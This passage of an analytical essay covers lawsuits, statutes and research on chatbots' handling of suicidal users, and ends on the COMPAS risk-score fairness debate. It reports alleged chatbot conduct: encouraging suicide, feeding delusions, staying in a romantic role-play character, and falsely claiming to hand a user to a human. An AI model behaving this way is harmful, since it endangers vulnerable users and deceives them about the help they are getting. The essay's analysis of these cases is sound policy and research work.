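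OpenAI's argument about misuse looks weak. Misuse helps a manufacturer mainly when the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI estimates how many users discuss suicide each week, so it can hardly call such a conversation unforeseeable. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, also says that Adam used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. OpenAI's argument about causation is much stronger.

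No court has yet decided which side is right. In February 2026, an order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined Raine with 11 other cases over the Raines' objection. It also paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

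### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, fallen in love with it and taken its last replies as encouragement to die.

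The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American think tank AEI, summarises their main argument that the First Amendment protects speech and that courts have repeatedly refused to hold media companies liable for speech that allegedly led to a suicide. The defendants also argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbots write.

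Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Conway held that the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control, which was enough for the negligence claim to proceed. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. She also accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component. Goldman records her dismissing only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

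Conway accepted that users have a right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

Goldman, a law professor who opposes the ruling, calls that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about chatbots. A missing age check is clearly a defect and a single cruel sentence is clearly expression, but a tendency to agree with despairing users is harder to classify, because it comes from how the developer trained the model and shows only in the model's words. If courts treat that tendency as expression, product liability will cover the features around a conversation but not most of the behavior that DistressBench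 and VERA-MH test.

Higher courts will not decide the matter in this case. In January 2026, Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle, and ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Conway's ruling can still encourage other families to sue, but it does not bind other judges. In another case, OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

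### The suits over Gemini

Google faces a similar claim over its chatbot, Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, about two months after he began using Gemini for writing, shopping and travel plans. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* describes his family's complaint, which alleges that Gemini played a sentient "AI wife" and presented death as a way for them to be together. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* adds that he once asked whether this was role-play, and that Gemini allegedly dismissed his doubt.

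The family blames Gemini's design, saying Google built it never to break character and to treat distress as "a storytelling opportunity". Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that AI models are not perfect. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and resume the story in the next.

In another suit, filed in November 2026, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini on school laptops drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

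### Whether a different reply would have prevented a death

A family suing over a death must show that the chatbot's replies contributed to it, however dreadful they were. In California, the family must prove that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it generally does not count if the death would have happened anyway. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causes, with exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

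An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that of 1,000 people in similar danger, 20 die after poor replies from a chatbot, and that 12 would have died after good ones. The poor replies cost eight lives. But if nothing else distinguishes the 20 people who died, the chance that a good reply would have saved any particular one is 8 in 20, or 40 per cent, and every family would lose. In general, if poor replies multiply the risk of death by *r* and never save anyone, the probability that they caused a given death is

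(*r* − 1) / *r*,

which exceeds one half only if *r* is greater than 2. Nobody knows *r* for any chatbot, and researchers could not ethically find out by giving suicidal people bad replies on purpose.

Families therefore have to rely on evidence about the individual. The most useful evidence would show that the person was wavering when somebody nearby could have helped. Adam Raine's message about leaving a sign for someone to find is evidence of this kind, because his family might have stopped him if ChatGPT had encouraged him to let them see the sign. OpenAI's claim that others had ignored his appeals would weaken this argument, if true. Garcia's claim about warnings depends on what a mother would have done with better information, rather than on the effect of any particular reply.

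Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside a state suit over Adams's, which involves the same chats. Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide.

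A company can win a lawsuit over a death because the plaintiffs fail to prove that its chatbot caused it, even if the chatbot behaved unacceptably. Encouraging someone to die is wrong even if the person ignores it, just as drunk driving is wrong even if the driver gets home safely. These lawsuits also do not cover the far more numerous conversations in which a chatbot replied badly but the user was unharmed.

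### When nobody but the chatbot knows

Sophie Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue. NPR reported in August 2026 that she had confided in ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts and hidden their depth from everyone else. She was living with her parents at the time, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. The log of her chats is nearly 1,800 pages long and also contains recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy.

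When Sophie told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, though her mother says Sophie could not act on much of the advice. A lawsuit would probably have focused on whether the advice was defective. It might never have addressed the harder question of what someone should do when they alone know that a person is suicidal.

A human therapist who learns that a patient is suicidal is expected to assess the danger, agree on a safety plan, check that the patient follows it, and arrange more intensive care if necessary. If the danger is serious, the therapist may break confidentiality to tell a relative or the emergency services, and in the most severe cases can seek to have the patient held in hospital. A therapist who fails to take reasonable precautions may be liable for malpractice.

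California's courts distinguish the duty to prevent suicide from the duty to protect other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, an appeal court declined to extend that ruling to require warning a suicidal patient's parents, but accepted that a psychiatrist must take reasonable steps to prevent the suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional.

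In lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account and that staff who reviewed it recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in November 2026 that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, so it did not have a psychotherapist's duty to protect others.

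The moral question remains even if the licence settles the legal one. Therapists have these duties because they are trained to recognise danger, their patients tell them about it, and they can act on it. A chatbot also receives these disclosures, often more of them than a therapist does. It usually can't visit, phone a colleague or verify who is typing, but the company that runs it has staff, contact details and software that detects danger. A therapist also knows each patient, whereas OpenAI would have to choose among more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning. It would be reasonable to require companies to review the most serious cases and offer a live connection to a trained person, but requiring them to call the police in every case would produce too many false alarms.

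Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", which applies when someone takes on the task of protecting another person and does it carelessly, whether or not they hold a licence. The theory might also fit an allegation by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide. They claim that ChatGPT told him it was handing the conversation to a human and then continued it itself, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A false promise of help may be worse than no promise, because the person may stop looking for help elsewhere. But courts should apply the theory with care, since a company that fears liability for an imperfect alert may decide not to offer alerts.

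The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, argue most directly for a duty to tell someone. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death in April 2026 and that OpenAI never alerted them. His mother was asleep in the same house. The case for telling a parent is stronger here than for Rottenberg, who was an adult.

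### What the statutes require

California and New York were the first American states to require companion chatbots to have a plan for suicidal users.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Products | Chatbots with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters |
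| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts; refer users to a crisis service |
| Reminders that it is an AI | When a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours |
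| Reporting | Protocol published online; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

Both laws exempt customer service bots, and California's also exempts most video game characters and voice assistants. Both laws clearly cover apps like Character.AI. It is less certain whether they cover ChatGPT, since people use it for spreadsheets as well as companionship. ChatGPT probably meets California's broad definition, because it remembers users and can meet social needs. New York's definition is narrower, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside it because it seldom asks about feelings unprompted.

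Plaintiffs can sue under California's law only if the violation injured them, so they again have to prove causation. New York's attorney general can enforce that state's law without connecting a missing protocol to anyone's death. But New Yorkers who are harmed cannot sue under it, and would have to use older theories such as negligence.

Other laws deal with what a chatbot claims to be or who is responsible for the harm it causes. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. California's AB 489 forbids AI systems from implying that they hold a health-care licence. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation in other ways. Washington state's HB 2225, passed in 2026, comes closer to regulating the conversation itself because it also limits manipulative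 techniques that keep minors engaged.

State attorneys general are also using consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, including by failing to discourage suicide. This is a standard of honesty, so a company could meet it by admitting that its chatbot handles crises badly.

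Two U.S. senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, could take a stricter approach. In November 2025 it asked an advisory committee about mental-health devices built on language models, using the example of a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. The advisers saw a possible benefit for people who can't get care, but wanted good trials, monitoring after release, a clear procedure for suicidal patients and the involvement of a human clinician. They were warier of devices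 sold without a prescription or intended for children.

Their advice does not bind the agency, which had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health at that point. It would also do little for most people who confide in chatbots, because the agency's authority depends largely on a product's intended use. An app that claims to treat depression may need authorisation, but a general assistant that makes no such claim usually does not. Rottenberg's "Harry", for example, was ChatGPT with a prompt she had found on Reddit.

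### Complying with the law and counselling badly

Suppose a man tells a companion chatbot that he is a burden and has thought of ending his life. The chatbot shows him a crisis line number and then agrees that his family would manage better without him. The company has published its protocol and will count the referral in its yearly report. A lawyer could argue that the protocol failed to prevent harmful content, but SB 243 requires the company to maintain a protocol, and courts have not yet decided whether one bad reply violates that requirement.

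OpenAI and Google have already responded to lawsuits by pointing to their chatbots' many referrals. DistressBench reports a recognition-action gap, in which a chatbot notices a crisis but omits some of the help needed, even in replies that name a crisis line. Neither state requires a chatbot to ask whether the user is safe or requires that a parent be warned.

The wording of SB 243 might discourage good practice. The yearly report it requires must describe protocols that prohibit a chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation. A cautious company could take this as a reason never to ask users directly whether they are thinking of suicide. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated that omission as seriously harmful more often than any other. A sensible regulator would read the requirement more narrowly.

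The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in danger, because a company improved its detector, or because the detector reacts to song lyrics. It also leaves out the people the detector missed. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to report how often their chatbots raised suicide first. That figure would have been more useful, given the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did, but legislators removed the requirement. Supporters of the final version said it addressed the harms without requiring needless paperwork or anything technically impossible.

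State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, presented it as a basis for further regulation. That is a fair defence, because officials can check for a protocol and a referral notice without judging what a good counsellor would say. The statute also leaves other legal duties in place, so a family can still sue for negligence over a reply that followed the protocol.

OpenAI welcomed the law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Industry groups fought harder against AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom vetoed it because he feared it might amount to a total ban on teenagers using such products. The objection has some force, because no developer could honestly promise that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. A law could instead require companies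 to publish how often their chatbots fail an independent test and set a maximum rate for the worst failures.

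## The Therabot trial and the evidence on what happens to users

A legal limit on chatbot failures would protect people only if the replies that pass a test also leave users better off. Clinicians can judge a reply, but they can't tell from the text whether the person who read it called a friend or was alive a month later. Researchers have to follow users to find that out, and preferably compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

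### The Therabot trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so the groups are alike on average at the start and a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau ran such a trial of Therabot, a smartphone app that a team at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. They published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Therabot was trained on example dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change harmful habits of thought and behaviour.

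The 210 participants were American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial gave Therabot to 106 of them and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours in conversation.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 per cent in the eating disorder group. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

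The people on the waiting list also improved, as people with depression often do. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, average depression scores fell by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points without it, so about half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The other 3.7 points are still a worthwhile gain for an app.

Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results with those of outpatient therapy, but no participant was assigned to a therapist. The control group was on a waiting list, so the trial also cannot show how much of the gain came from what Therabot wrote and how much from daily attention or the hope of getting better. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to compare Therabot with an active control, a group that receives some other help, and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

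### People at risk of suicide

The trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Some participants still expressed suicidal thoughts during the trial. When Therabot detected these thoughts, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line.

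Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal ideation, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Heinz said the team had to be ready to intervene, possibly immediately.

The Therabot trial tested a chatbot together with the clinicians who monitored it. There were 15 safety interventions among 106 users, or about one for every seven users. At that rate, an app with a million users would need over 140,000 interventions in a similar period, but most chatbots that people confide in have no clinical team.

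The trial is good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot under supervision can relieve symptoms over two months in adults who are not in acute danger, but it provides almost no evidence about counselling someone in a crisis. Crises were so rare among the participants that the average improvement in symptoms would barely change if the app handled one badly. Heinz reached a similar conclusion, saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

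Other trials have even stricter exclusion criteria. A protocol from Woebot Health (2023), which made an earlier therapy chatbot, excludes people who have suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who attempted suicide in the past year. Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study* describes a trial of chatbots used alongside ordinary therapy, which excludes anyone ever hospitalised for suicidality. *Implementing a suicide risk management protocol* (2025) notes that researchers often exclude such people because they fear for participants' safety and their own liability. That is understandable, but the best evidence therefore omits the people for whom a bad reply is most dangerous.

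### What users say about their own crises

Later trials have done little to fill this gap. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone, but it was designed to measure depression, anxiety and well-being, not suicidal thoughts or attempts. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on how chatbots reply about suicide and self-harm, and called for studies of how the replies affect people afterwards.

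Surveys of users provide some evidence. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three quarters of all respondents said the conversations were often or very often helpful, and 3 per cent said they were often or very often harmful.

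Respondents with suicidal thoughts reported as much benefit as the others but more harm. Overall, 54 per cent said that a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among people who had actively thought of killing themselves, 67 per cent said so, compared with 44 per cent of those who had not. So did 19 of the 21 respondents who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. Heavier use probably does not explain the difference, because frequent users did not report more of such chatbot behaviour than occasional ones. People who are more unwell may raise more dangerous subjects.

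In the survey, respondents whose chatbots had helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to say that, after a conversation, they had delayed acting on an urge to harm or kill themselves. Other users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. They may be right, but their accounts are weak evidence that chatbots prevent suicide.

Users' reports alone can't show that a chatbot got them through a crisis, partly because suicidal urges often pass. Suppose that 100 people talk to a chatbot during a crisis and 95 of them would have survived the night without it. All 95 could sincerely say that the chatbot got them through. Surveys also miss anyone who died after a bad conversation, and they may miss people who stopped using the chatbot because they found it useless. To separate the chatbot's effect from the passing of the urge, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people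 who did something else that night.

Even the respondents' accounts are mixed. Of the 107 who said staying safe from such urges was very or extremely important to them, 61 per cent said AI helped with it often or almost every time. Respondents' reports of harm need the same caution, since the survey did not check them against the conversations.

### Whether people follow a referral

DistressBench and similar tests reward a chatbot for giving a crisis referral, but a referral can help only if the person acts on it, and many people do not. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide called it. Many patients also miss their follow-up care after leaving an emergency department. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have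 improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour, and people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help.

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found something similar for chatbots. Of its respondents, 89 per cent had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those approved of it. But such suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.86, a range that includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. Most respondents were already in treatment, so they had less need of a referral.

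Suggesting a friend, relative or peer did better, with an odds ratio of 2.00 for contacting someone the user trusted. Telling developers to have chatbots suggest friends instead of helplines would be premature, because people with close friends may mention them, which gives the chatbot somebody to suggest.

The respondents' reasons for turning to AI partly explain why a phone number may not be enough. The most common reason, given by 62 per cent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About half as many could not afford professional help, and one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. A counsellor who learned this could start by looking for someone to sit with him.

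Chatbots seldom ask suicidal users what is stopping them from seeking help. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history. In 99.7 per cent of conversations, the first reply recommended outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the recommendation at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never dropped it. The chatbots urged the user to seek help after a refusal in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2 per cent of them.

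In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped repeating referrals sooner. This does not necessarily make the newer versions less safe, because persistence is a doubtful measure of safety. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about the user's safety in over 90 per cent of their replies to refusals, compared with 2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. No real people took part in the audit, so it cannot show whether repeating referrals or asking about safety leads more people to accept help. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

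Even less is known about what happens when someone does make contact. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that counsels people by text message, has heard from people who learned of it through a chatbot, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, which relays a TIME report. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line said it is still unclear how a chatbot should hand a person over and how effective its recommendations are.

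Counting the people who reach a helpline from chatbots would not settle the matter, because 500 a week could be most of those referred or one in a thousand. Researchers would also need to know how many people saw the helpline's number, how many used it, how many reached a counsellor and how they were some weeks later. The chatbot company holds the first figure and the helpline holds the next two, but helplines have good reason to protect the anonymity of the people who contact them.

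### How large a trial would have to be

Suicide is a common cause of death, but it is rare in any group small enough for an ordinary trial. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, put the number of suicides worldwide at over 720,000 a year, which is about 9 per 100,000 people.

If *p*₁ is the share of people who would die without the chatbot and *p*₂ the share who would die with it, a trial needs roughly

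*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each of its two groups. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ is squared, so when it is tiny the number of people becomes enormous.

The table shows the total for a one-year trial. The first rate is the worldwide rate, and the other two are hypothetical rates for a high-risk group.

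| Outcome | Rate without the chatbot | People needed if it halves the rate | People needed if it cuts the rate by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 9 in 100,000 | 1,050,000 | 4,880,000 |
| Suicide, high-risk group | 500 in 100,000 | 18,800 | 87,500 |
| Suicide attempt, high-risk group | 10,000 in 100,000 | 860 | 4,000 |

Even if Therabot's 210 participants had the high-risk group's suicide rate, about six trials of that size and length would produce one death on average. The absence of deaths in one such trial would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the chatbot prevents suicide.

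A trial could recruit enough participants if it enrolled people at high risk and counted suicide attempts instead of deaths. But a chatbot that reduced attempts might not reduce deaths to the same extent. Suicidal thoughts are even more common and easier to measure, though most people who have them never attempt suicide.

Recruiting people at high risk also makes it indefensible to use a waiting list as the comparison group. Judges who aren't given a risk score can still decide their cases, but suicidal people on a waiting list would go without help for eight weeks. The comparison group therefore has to receive decent care, which probably makes the difference between the groups smaller and increases the number of participants needed. Keeping the comparison group away from chatbots is difficult too. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) found that a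 fifth of the adolescents and young adults surveyed already used them for mental health advice.

### Designs that could give better evidence

One solution is to give everyone the usual care and add a chatbot for half of them. The trial in *Therapy and Tech Study* does this with 204 people already in therapy. The same design could include suicidal patients if a clinical team monitored both groups. Such a trial would show whether a chatbot adds anything to treatment, but not how it affects someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid the depth of her suicidal thoughts from her therapist.

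Jaroszewski (2025) recommends that researchers who admit people at risk to trials choose eligibility criteria carefully, check on participants often without demanding much of them, and plan how to respond when the danger rises. *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of trials of digital cognitive behavioural therapy and proposes guidelines for assessing suicidal people and reporting why a trial excludes them. If researchers followed these guidelines, readers could at least see which people a trial's results don't cover.

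When researchers can't run a trial, they can emulate one by describing the trial they would have run, then using existing data to compare people who are similar except in how much they used AI. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* did this with 19,099 American adults from three waves of a survey between June 2024 and January 2025. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that people who used generative AI several times a week or more had no significant difference in depressive symptoms at follow-up.

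That result is mildly reassuring about everyday use, but the study counted AI use at work and school as well as for personal matters. An average over 19,099 people could also hide serious harm to a few, and the researchers want continued monitoring of vulnerable groups. Emulation has a further weakness for studying crises, which is that people may turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse. If the survey missed that change, the chatbot would appear to have caused it.

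A trial that compares two kinds of referral would be easier to justify than one that withholds help. A company could refer every user in danger to a working crisis line, and randomly choose whether the chatbot also asks what makes calling difficult and offers to help with it. With users' consent and the helpline's cooperation, researchers could count how many people in each group reached a counsellor. If 10 per cent did so after the referral alone and 15 per cent after the added question and offer of help, a trial of about 1,400 people would probably detect the difference.

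## COMPAS and the dispute over what makes a risk score fair

Outcomes are easier to follow for risk scores than for chatbots. Researchers have checked COMPAS against criminal records more often than perhaps any other score, but they still disagree about whether it is fair. Both sides accept most of the numbers but disagree about which ones have to be equal for Black and white defendants. No realistic score could make all of them equal.

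### How COMPAS scores a defendant

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, an American company that now trades as equivant, designed it to help officials decide how to supervise and treat offenders. Some judges also consult it when setting bail or sentencing, and some parole boards consult it when considering release.

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. The full questionnaire has 137 items on topics such as previous arrests, family, friends, work and drug use, but none about race. Most of the items describe a person's needs, such as drug treatment, and do not affect the risk scores. Northpointe has disclosed the main inputs to its general recidivism score, which include age, age at first arrest and criminal history, but it treats the formula as a trade secret.

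COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score is a rank against a comparison sample, not a probability, so an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Defendants awaiting trial also receive scores for violence and for failing to appear in court.

### ProPublica's findings in Broward County

COMPAS became famous in May 2016 when ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, published its investigation *Machine Bias*. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They searched the county's criminal records for new offences, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

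For their main comparison, they used 7,214 people with two years of records and counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The table gives their results for Black and white defendants, with the first three rows calculated from their counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
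| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled 805 of 1,795 Black people higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white people. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving a low-risk label to nearly half of those who were rearrested.

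The journalists also compared defendants who were the same age and sex and had similar records, charges and later arrests. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because it left out some facts that COMPAS uses, such as age at first arrest.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in the data. ProPublica kept people without two years of records if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. This raised the two-year recidivism rate in its data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main charge still stands. But it makes COMPAS look better than it is. If the error rates stay the same and the base rate drops to 36.2 per cent, the positive predictive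 value for all defendants falls from 61 per cent to about 52.

### The case for each side

Northpointe replied that July in a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, who argued that ProPublica had used the wrong test of fairness and that COMPAS was fair by the proper tests. The score was about equally good at ranking Black and white defendants by risk, and a high label meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Other researchers similarly defended COMPAS on the basis of calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.

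ProPublica's own figures support this defence. The positive predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, so the label did not overstate Black defendants' chance of rearrest relative to white defendants'. The score ranked the right person as higher risk in 62.3 per cent of pairs of Black defendants and 62.5 per cent of pairs of white defendants.

Equal meaning across races matters because the judge sees the score before anybody knows what the defendant will do. Suppose a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants but 45 per cent for Black ones. A judge who treated everyone with a 7 alike would be too harsh on Black defendants, and would have to take race into account to be accurate.

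A tool's false positive rate can also change even if the court treats the people the tool mislabels exactly as before. Suppose that 100 people in a group will not reoffend and the tool labels 40 of them high risk. If the police start arresting people for trivial offences, they may add another 100 people to the group who will not reoffend and whom the tool correctly labels low risk. The false positive rate drops from 40 to 20 per cent, but the same 40 people are still wrongly labelled high risk.

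ProPublica replied that Northpointe's customers are mainly judges, and that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals. A Black man who would not have reoffended gains nothing from knowing that most other people with his score did. He can reasonably complain if his chance of being mislabelled is nearly twice that of a white man who also would not have reoffended.

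This complaint is especially strong in a criminal court. Most legal systems treat punishing an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go, and a person held because of a mistaken forecast is in a similar position to someone wrongly convicted. Even if the state has to make some mistakes of this kind, it needs a good reason for making them much more often with one race. Northpointe's figures show that the label is equally reliable for both races, but they don't measure how often people of each race who would not have reoffended are labelled high risk.

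### Why a score cannot satisfy both

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, published in 2017. Her argument needs only the definitions of the error rates. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *Np* of them reoffend. The tool labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of these high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every reoffender whom the tool labels correctly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

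FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (*p*), the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. An invented example shows the size of the effect for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
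| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| All labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

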